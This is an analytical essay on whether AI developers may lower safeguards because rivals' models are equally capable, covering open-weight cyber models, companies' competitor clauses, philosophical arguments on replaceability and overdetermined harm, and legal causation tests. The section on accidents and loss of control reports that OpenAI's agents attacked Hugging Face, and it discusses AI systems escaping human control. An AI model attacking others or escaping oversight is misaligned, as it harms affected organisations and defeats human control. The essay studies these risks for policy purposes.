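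In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was answering people who had predicted much worse. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

The weakness in Lambert's argument is that it draws a conclusion about a release with no delay from what happened after a delay. GLM-5.3 arrived about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview, and defenders had used that time. Kumari reports that Glasswing participants identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to the forum essay, Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of them thanks to Mythos. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosed flaws after the announcement. In the numerical example,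 the two cases differ by $24 million.

How much the delay achieved is uncertain. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and attackers might never have found most of the 10,000 flaws. Mythos also found only one minor flaw in cURL, a widely used program that many other tools had already checked. But Lambert's evidence can't show that the 20 weeks made no difference. A month was also a short time to look for harm, since criminals have to learn to use a new tool and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

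His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. To use the exploit from Epoch AI's experiment, a criminal would have to get Firefox users to visit a particular page before the next update, and then make money from what the page stole.

On 30 October, after a wave of serious disclosures, Lambert partly changed his position. He still largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He accepted that "fine" understated the expensive and disruptive change that software companies now faced. He also accepted that some people who had warned of a new period of instability had been reasonable, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted "chaos" in April. Lambert thought the chaos had so far reached only organisations that run large digital services.

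Others thought the argument about Mythos missed the point. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued that criminals would gain more from a capable model they could run privately than from a better one they couldn't get. A column in Lawfare called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to put more effort into securing their systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepted that criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, but argued that society would see the damage and could respond afterwards, which might be impossible with a hostile superintelligence. For harms like these, a society can learn from the first months and then respond. It can't recall the model, though, so the response has to come from better defences or from policy on later releases.

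### The disclosures of October 2026

The disclosures that made Lambert nervous came mostly between 16 and 23 October, and commentators soon called the month "Black October". The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that experts had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work. Two groups of defenders then found the flaws with AI. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's leading models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz used its own. Details leaked before a fix was ready.

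Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a security company's review from early November, describes what attackers did next. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. Attempts then became widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The clearest case was a campaign that took over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Attackers also used flaws in the media software Plex to install cryptocurrency-mining programs. Nobody had publicly reported an attack through the most severe flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, or confirmed malicious use of eight compromised keys belonging to the certificate company eMudhra.

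Very little of this evidence involves open-weight models. Defenders found the PHP flaws using closed or in-house models. Investigators saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers of the group that attacked the firewalls, but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The PHP exploit rarely works unchanged on a second server, so it has to be adapted to each new target. Hacktron also tested which models could do this. Leading closed models succeeded in hours, while none of the open-weight models it tried succeeded. The company expects that difference to shrink.

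The number of disclosed flaws is rising, but Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that more disclosures would mean people are finding more flaws, not that attackers are succeeding more often. Many of the flaws had existed for years, and attackers can no longer use the ones that users repair.

The lack of cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. But the documentation comes largely from the companies that run those models and can see what their customers do. No company can see what an attacker does with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on a private computer. Investigators have to infer the model from what an attack leaves behind,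 and they can rarely tell from an exploit which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

The public evidence up to early November therefore indicates that, since late August, anyone with some money and skill has been able to get help with browser exploits that only a few restricted models offered in April. It does not show how many attacks have resulted, or that any of October's damage was caused by attacks using an open-weight model. The baseline has probably risen again since then. Ament and colleagues wrote that the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro were due in early November, and that early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If the weights came out on time, a developer assessing a new cyber model in December 2026 would have to compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro as well.

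## Using a competitor's model as the baseline

Suppose a developer's model refuses dangerous requests, and then a rival releases an equally capable model that answers them. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so the first developer's safeguards may no longer prevent much harm. Some safety frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards in this situation. Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, and GovAI found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

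### What the clauses allow

| Policy | What sets off the clause | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or will soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
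| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Possibly not adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards, on several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level |

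Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause is the narrowest of the later ones because it concerns protecting model weights from theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, it must

- rigorously confirm that the rival's model has changed the level of risk;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
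- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, but OpenAI could still weaken them considerably. If its safeguards stop 95 per cent of misuse attempts and the rival's stop 60 per cent, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 61 per cent and still meet the condition. Only its judgement about overall risk would prevent that, and the clause doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. In May 2026 OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, though by August it was planning a revision that could change the clause.

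### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its safeguards as firm commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The competitor clause was in a footnote, and using it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many people had understood the promise to pause as binding.

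Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors did less. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with weaker requirements and adds stronger ones if competitors adopt them too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and it promised to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. But more demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

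Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delaying a model in two situations that depend on its competitors. Both commitments apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

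Neither promise applies when one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards. The old clause would have let Anthropic lower its requirements in roughly that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to do so.

The new policy also has rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If Anthropic believes the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. These rules make the argument more visible and harder to use casually, though Anthropic still makes the comparison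 itself.

Anthropic now uses two baselines. For its threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the baseline is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model that crosses the threshold, it may take current competitors into account. A rival's release therefore doesn't affect whether a model crosses the threshold, but it can make Anthropic more willing to release a model that does.

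### Three judgements about a rival

GovAI divides the decision to lower safeguards into three judgements, each of which a company can get wrong.

The company must decide whether the rival's model has the dangerous capability, which developers find hard even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own.

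The developer must then decide whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from how a model behaves. Two companies can also get similar protection from different methods. GovAI adds that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

Finally, the company must decide how much it can lower its safeguards without meaningfully raising total risk. If it has an 80 per cent chance of getting each judgement right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51 per cent chance of getting all three right. The errors may also be biased, since a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate the safeguards on it.

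Open-weight models make the first two judgements easier because anyone can test the model directly, and users can train its refusals away, so nobody needs to know what secret filters the developer uses. Even so, a company could choose which tests to cite depending on whether it wanted to call GLM-5.3 "comparable" to its own model. The tests of browser exploits would support that claim, while the tests of long attacks would count against it.

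### Would attackers use the rival's model anyway?

Even if a company judges the rival's model and safeguards correctly, lowering its own safeguards can help attackers. GovAI lists three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, and doubts that any of them does.

A rival's model counts towards the baseline only for attackers who know about it. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 2 per cent chance of success without AI and a 10 per cent chance with help from either the rival's model or the first developer's. Sixty know about the rival's poorly guarded model and use it, while the other 40 know only the first developer's famous product, which refuses to help. On average, 6.8 attacks succeed. If the famous product stops refusing, the average rises to 10, an increase of almost half, even though the two models are equally capable.

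Professional criminals probably keep up with new models better than amateurs do, so this condition is more likely to hold for them. Unfortunately, OpenAI's clause could also make it more likely to hold, because a company that publicly explains that a rival's model is very capable and poorly guarded is telling attackers which model to use.

Switching must also be easy. GovAI thinks it usually is, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be an exception, because the user may have to rent computing power or find a company that hosts the model.

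The condition GovAI considers least likely to hold is that attackers gain nothing from using both models. Suppose an attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it. With one model, the attacker has an 80% chance of finding the flaw and a 10% chance of exploiting it, and with the other model these chances are reversed. Either model alone gives an overall chance of 8%, so they look equally dangerous. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does best has a 64% chance, eight times as high.

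The gain shrinks when one model is as good as the other at nearly everything. For example, based on Zhipu AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 would probably add little for someone who already had Mythos 5. A company can't tell from a single overall score whether this applies to its model. It would have to compare the models step by step, or test people who have both.

### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker needs only one model that will help, so the risk of misuse depends mainly on the most helpful model attackers can get. Accidents can happen to anyone who uses a faulty model, so they increase with the number of users.

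Suppose a chatbot without proper safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in 100,000 users a year. A rival with 10 million users would harm 100 people a year. If a company with 50 million users then removed the same safeguards, it would harm another 500. The rival's lack of safeguards would not reduce the risk to those 500, because ordinary customers don't seek out the least safe chatbot.

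GovAI remarks that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because attackers, unlike airline passengers, may seek out the option with the weakest safeguards.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If each of two systems independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 per cent. For ten systems, it is nearly 10 per cent. The combined risk would be lower if the systems tended to fail together because of a shared flaw. It could be higher if escaped systems exchanged code or made one another's behaviour worse, which GovAI considers possible.

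After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of all tests and trial-and-error training in which its more capable models use tools. A rival's failure to monitor its own agents wouldn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break out, so it would give OpenAI no safety reason to drop its monitoring. OpenAI's competitor clause covers every category of risk that its framework tracks, including AI research, and has no separate rule for risks that add up across companies in this way. The condition about overall risk should still rule out most such reductions in safeguards, if OpenAI applies it correctly.

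### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights in August 2025, so it had to consider how attackers could modify the model as well as what it would do as released. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, the training used capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI then compared the retrained versions with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

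OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. Even after the retraining, gpt-oss did worse than o3. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase what such models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said both results contributed to its decision to release the model.

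The comparison with o3 used a threshold that doesn't change when competitors release models. OpenAI's researchers reasoned that o3 was below the High threshold and gpt-oss was below o3, so gpt-oss was below High too. The threshold is still relative, though, because High for biology is defined against the tools of 2021. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

The comparison with open-weight models that were already available supported the release of gpt-oss, but OpenAI didn't need its competitor clause. gpt-oss was below High, so it didn't require the safeguards that the clause would let OpenAI lower. If it had been above High, OpenAI could hardly have used the clause to release it on the grounds that similar open-weight models existed. The clause would still have required safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and OpenAI could not have maintained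 them once users had the weights.

OpenAI's test was stricter than testing the model as released, because it allowed for what a skilled attacker might do with the weights. But "worst case" meant the worst that OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025, and someone with better training methods could later make the same weights more capable. The researchers also measured what the model could do, which doesn't show how much it would help a person.

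### How the least careful developer can set the standard

Competitor clauses can spread one company's decision to the whole industry. Suppose five developers each face 100 attackers, and each developer's safeguards stop 95 per cent of them. One developer then weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60 per cent, and the others follow. The table shows how many attackers get help at each stage if they stay with their usual model, and how many do if they all move to the least guarded one.

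| Situation | Attackers stay | Attackers move |
|---|---|---|
| All five developers stop 95 per cent | 25 | 25 |
| One developer drops to 60 per cent | 60 | 200 |
| The other four follow | 200 | 200 |
| The first developer returns to 95 per cent, the others don't | 165 | 200 |

The four developers who follow add 140 successful requests for help if attackers stay with their usual model, but none if all attackers move. In the second case, the four can correctly say that their stronger safeguards were no longer preventing anything.

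Following still does damage in that case, because it makes the first developer's mistake harder to undo. If the other four had kept their safeguards, a regulator could have brought the number back to 25 by persuading one company to change its mind, but after they follow, it has to persuade all five. This argument is weaker if the first developer released an open-weight model, which it can't take back.

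GovAI calls the quick version of this process a "race to the bottom". It can also happen slowly if each company lowers its safeguards by an amount that seems negligible, which is a form of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival would slow the race but not stop it, since every company could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one.

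The least careful developer may be one that has published no safety framework. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies and found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu AI. A company without a published framework could still take precautions, and when Zhipu AI later released GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks. But companies with frameworks have no agreed standard to hold Zhipu AI to.

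The developers reply that a costly safeguard protects nobody if it doesn't reduce total risk. The cost can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If attackers can download an equally useful model, a company might protect people better by spending the money on fixing software flaws or detecting disease outbreaks. As the table shows, the developers are right about the immediate effect on misuse when attackers do switch to the other model, but that doesn't mean the company will spend the savings on protecting people.

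Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument depends on how much safety research needs the best models, and on whether a company that stays in front will use its position as it promises. Anthropic benefits commercially from staying in front, so outsiders have reason to want evidence on both points.

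Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real and came to view the rewrite more favourably. They argue that under the old policy, a company that wanted to go ahead would have had an incentive to understate its marginal contribution. They prefer a company to admit what it won't do alone. However, they worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing the additional information that Anthropic now promises. Developers could then race to lower their promises even before any of them lowers a safeguard.

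Competition can also push standards up. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to build more powerful systems faster, and that a company can set a good example without being in the lead. Amodei's method probably works best for inexpensive practices that recruits and customers notice, which excludes many of the safeguards that companies would be most tempted to drop.

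### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so any use of the clause should leave a record. The company's best-documented safety decisions of 2026 tightened its precautions rather than relaxing them. It required stronger safeguards for Astra, and in November it said it was pausing internal training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

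Anthropic's February rewrite came closest to the reasoning of a competitor clause. Anthropic weakened its commitments for future models because it predicted that competitors might not match them. The old clause would have required another developer to have crossed a threshold or be about to, but Anthropic did not claim in the rewrite that a particular rival had crossed one with weaker safeguards. In July it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others overtake them, "has not yet arisen".

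Anthropic also slowed down without waiting for others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic adopted by itself is much shorter than he thinks advisable.

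Anthropic's promises to delay, which depend on its competitors, may soon matter more. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. The company's threshold is instead a doubling of the past rate of progress, and Anthropic said in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI's help were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. If progress does reach twice its past rate, Anthropic will have to judge where its competitors stand, because it has promised to delay if they are far behind or equally careful, but not if they are close behind and less careful.

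## Whether it matters that someone else would supply it

A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker is relying on the replaceability argument, which is much older than AI. The argument is that someone else would do this anyway, so it makes no difference if I do it, and therefore I do nothing wrong. That it makes no difference is a claim about marginal risk. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't automatically follow that the company does nothing wrong.

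### The scientist and the replacement

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines the argument that an act is excusable if someone else would do it anyway (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in a similar way. If the defence works in these cases, it would excuse almost any wrong, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

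Glover nevertheless takes the argument seriously, because he thinks people should judge acts by their consequences. He replies that those who use it usually leave some consequences out. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research instead, may lower the standing of such work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also spread, an effect Glover calls a spiral. He compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying makes others less willing to buy. He admits that these side effects don't always make refusing the better choice. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers influences almost nobody, and might do more good by taking the job.

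Glover also warns against treating a very small effect as no effect. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice losing one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. A fraud model that adds a few pence to the losses of each of a million people does harm in the same way. The replaceability argument applies only when the harm would be the same size without the supplier's contribution.

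*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) compares careers by asking what would happen if someone else took the job. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, taking the job saves one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm, arguing that an engineer who joins an oil company makes nobody worse off if a replacement would have polluted at least as much, and can do good by giving away part of the salary. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

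Some people reject the comparison with a single replacement. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran who said that everyone in mortgage securitisation would together have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they caused. That could be true even if each of them was replaceable.

An AI company that invokes Schindler would have to show that it does less harm than the company that would otherwise take its place, and that its presence keeps that company out. Only one person fills a job, either the scientist or a replacement, but a company that releases a model usually adds a supplier without removing its rivals. Attackers can then use both models, each for the step it does best. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had promoted the replaceability argument, cautioned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*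 (2015) that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis to be confident of it.

### Two suppliers, each sufficient

Suppose companies A and B each release a model that gives an attacker all the help needed for an attack that does $100 million of damage. The attacker needs only one model, so if either company had withheld its own, the attacker would have used the other's and done the same damage. Each company can say that its release made no difference, but if neither had released a model, there would have been no attack. Adding up the two individual effects therefore gives zero, even though the releases together account for all $100 million. Philosophers call such a harm overdetermined.

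In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, an uninvolved person could be blamed, because the victim would also have lived if that person and both killers had all acted differently.

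Four years later Parfit withdrew part of this view. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft paper, he argued that the two killers act wrongly together, but that neither does so individually if each act is judged only by its actual results. Whether each is to blame depends on what each had reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other expects to kill, and is as guilty as any murderer. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely and acted wrongly by agreeing. If there was no agreement, each should still hold back if doing so has no downside and there is even the slightest chance that the other will too.

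On the later view, a company can't clear itself just by showing afterwards that a rival's model would have done the same damage. Its responsibility depends on what it knew about the rival when it released its own model, and on whether its plans encouraged the rival to go ahead.

### Dividing the harm into shares

The Shapley value is a standard way in economics to divide a joint result among participants. Each participant's share is their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined.

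| Order of release | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | $100 million | $0 |
| B first | $0 | $100 million |
| Average | $50 million | $50 million |

Each company's share is one half, and the shares always add up to the total. They can also reflect differences between the models. If B's model alone would have enabled only $60 million of damage, A would add $100 million by going first and $40 million by going second, an average of $70 million. B would add $60 million by going first and nothing by going second, an average of $30 million.

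Shares like these are a poor guide to what anyone should do. Parfit shows this with an example in which rising water has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them all out. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stand on the platform, each has a share of 20 lives. A rescuer who went by shares would stay for the 20 rather than leave to save the ten, and those ten people would die even though the other four rescuers were enough to save the miners.

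In a second version, there are only four rescuers, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the 100 miners is 25, so reasoning by shares favors leaving to save the 50, even though all 100 miners would then die. Parfit's remedy is to ignore the shares and compare the total outcome of each choice. According to *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), people still divide joint results this way when they should count what their own act changed.

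A share can also shrink even if nobody behaves better. If a third company releases an equivalent model, A's share falls from a half to a third, though the damage and A's conduct stay the same.

The same two releases therefore produce three different figures, because there are three questions.

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would change if A alone withheld its model? | A's but-for effect | Nothing |
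| What would change if both withheld? | Their joint effect | $100 million less damage |
| How should they split the bill? | Shapley value | $50 million each |

A company deciding what to do needs the first answer if it can't influence its rival. A regulator with power over both companies needs the second, and someone dividing compensation between them could use the third. The first answer doesn't settle whether the industry's releases are safe, even if a company presents it to a regulator as if it did.

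### How the law treats several causes

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test works for most accidents but fails for companies A and B, since each could argue that the other would have caused the harm anyway. Parfit quotes the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who wrote that in such cases a test of necessity "must break down altogether" unless a test of sufficiency supplements it.

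The American legal scholar Richard Wright combined the two in the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The attacker, the attacker's equipment and A's model are together sufficient for the attack without B's model, but they would not be sufficient if A's model were removed. A's release is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's.

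The test counts only actual conditions, so a model that B was only planning to release can't be one of them. Only A's release then counts as a cause, even if B would certainly have supplied the attacker a week later. Under this test, the fact that someone else would have done it doesn't change who caused the harm.

In a GovAI example with more defendants, a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No mine passes the but-for test, because the other four would still have been enough to cause the cancer. But any two mines form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to its pair, so all five are causes under Wright's test. GovAI says courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the mining companies liable.

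The House of Lords faced a different problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), a real asbestos case. Several employers had negligently exposed workers who later developed mesothelioma, and medical science could not establish whose asbestos was responsible. One employer's fibres might have done all the damage. The workers could not have satisfied Wright's test either, because nobody knew which exposures belonged in the set. The Lords made an exception to the usual rule and allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk.

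Victims of an AI-assisted attack could face the same gap in the evidence, since investigators can rarely tell which model wrote an exploit. But a court might not extend *Fairchild* to them. It would also have to decide other questions, such as whether the company owed them a duty of care and whether the attacker's crime relieves the company of responsibility.

Copying a careless competitor could worsen a company's legal position. GovAI suggests that a company that recognises a risk, adopts safeguards, and then weakens them because of a rival will find it hard to argue that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. GovAI presents this as a possibility and hasn't done a full legal analysis.

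### Three reckless developers

The forum post mentioned earlier for its example of three racing developers also contains a moral objection to using marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous AI. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another one is equally careless. According to the post, this obviously doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

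The conclusion is right, but marginal reasoning also leads to it. Each of the two laboratories adds its own risk to the total, just as each of several AI systems adds its own risk of loss of control, so the other laboratory's carelessness is no excuse. Cases where the risks don't add to each other are harder.

One of these is the three-developer example, which a commenter gave in reply to the post. The post had estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In the example, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building a deadly system and a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The commenter also assumed that each developer is equally likely to finish first, and that the world's fate depends on whether the first system is safe.

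With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent, and nine-tenths of that is 86.4 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. The third developer adds about a thirty-first of the total, far less than an equal share.

| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
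| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The Shapley value would assign each developer 29.76 points, the average of the three additions. The post's author accepted that the first estimate was naive and added that the real risks are not independent either, because the developers use similar technology. The commenter still called the scenario clearly terrible and was not defending the third developer.

Another commenter objected that people join AI companies because they expect to improve the odds, not because their marginal risk is small. In the example, if the third developer had a 50 per cent chance of making its system safe, with everything else unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be about 76 per cent, 10 points lower than with two developers. The third developer would need a chance of about 19 per cent, nearly twice that of its rivals, to avoid raising the risk. So a safer entrant could reduce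 the risk, but only if it was much safer and its arrival didn't make the others hurry, both of which every entrant has a motive to believe.

The post's author answered that they were criticizing the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, regardless of individuals' motives. The developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks, and a standard under which each takes the others' recklessness as given works against that. The author added that, with risks this high, even a selfish developer would probably not want to be the first to start. If so, all three would prefer that nobody built such a system, but each lacks confidence that the others will hold back.

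Glover considered a related worry, that it would be disastrous if everyone reasoned this way. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises the worry as people using specious arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover replied that someone could consistently hold such a morality and practise it in secret. A company that publishes its reasoning in a safety framework can't do this. Its rivals will read the framework as a forecast of what the company will do, and may lower their own standards.

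### When a single actor may take the others as given

The best reply to the post is that a company can choose only its own actions, so it should look at the consequences it can change. If A withholds its model and B releases an equivalent one anyway, the attacker does the same $100 million of damage and A's honest customers lose a useful product. Acting as if everyone else will do the right thing can be disastrous when they won't. Glover gives the example of a state that disarms because all states should, and is destroyed because the others kept their weapons.

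The reply holds under three conditions. Attackers must be able to get equivalent help from the rival, at the same time and with no more trouble. The harm must not grow with the number of suppliers, as it does with accidents and with the two careless laboratories. And the company's choice must not affect what other suppliers do, now or later.

Being nearly certain that a rival will supply a skill is often not enough to justify supplying it. Suppose A and B must decide at the same time, and withholding the skill would cost A and its customers $2 million. If B also withholds it, A's withholding prevents $100 million of damage. A should withhold if it sees more than a 2 per cent chance that B will, even though B will probably go ahead. Parfit makes the same point about voting. By one estimate, a voter in a large marginal American state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential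 election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected total benefit of that vote is twice the average person's benefit, which may well justify the trouble of voting.

The third condition is the hardest for a leading AI company to meet. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that people who make the best choice available, given what others do, may still fail to do what they ought. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade it to. Glover's obscure scientist could answer no to these questions. The leading AI developers are few, read one another's policies and compete for the same staff, so a company that hasn't tried to reach an agreement with the others can't know that one was impossible.

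The answer also depends on whether the rival has already released its model. No agreement can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a company deciding whether to release a close equivalent can reasonably take the rival's model as given. An agreement could still cover the rival's next model.

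## Availability tests in law and regulation

Lawmakers also have to decide when a supplier may argue that alternatives are available from others. Their rules differ on which alternatives count, who must be able to get them, and who checks the claim.

### Foreign availability in export control

A government that stops its companies from selling a machine abroad achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods with both civil and military uses, therefore has a procedure for lifting controls on such goods. BIS sets out the test in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It has four elements, and an item must meet all of them:

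- **Available in fact:** the buyer's country makes the item or can get it from another country.
- **Non-US source:** the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity:** there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- **Comparable quality:** it is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

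The third element comes closest to a calculation of marginal risk. For a country on BIS's list of "controlled countries", which includes China and Russia, the quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. If an army needs 100 machines, the control leaves it 80 short when it can buy only 20 elsewhere, but no longer restricts it when it can buy all 100.

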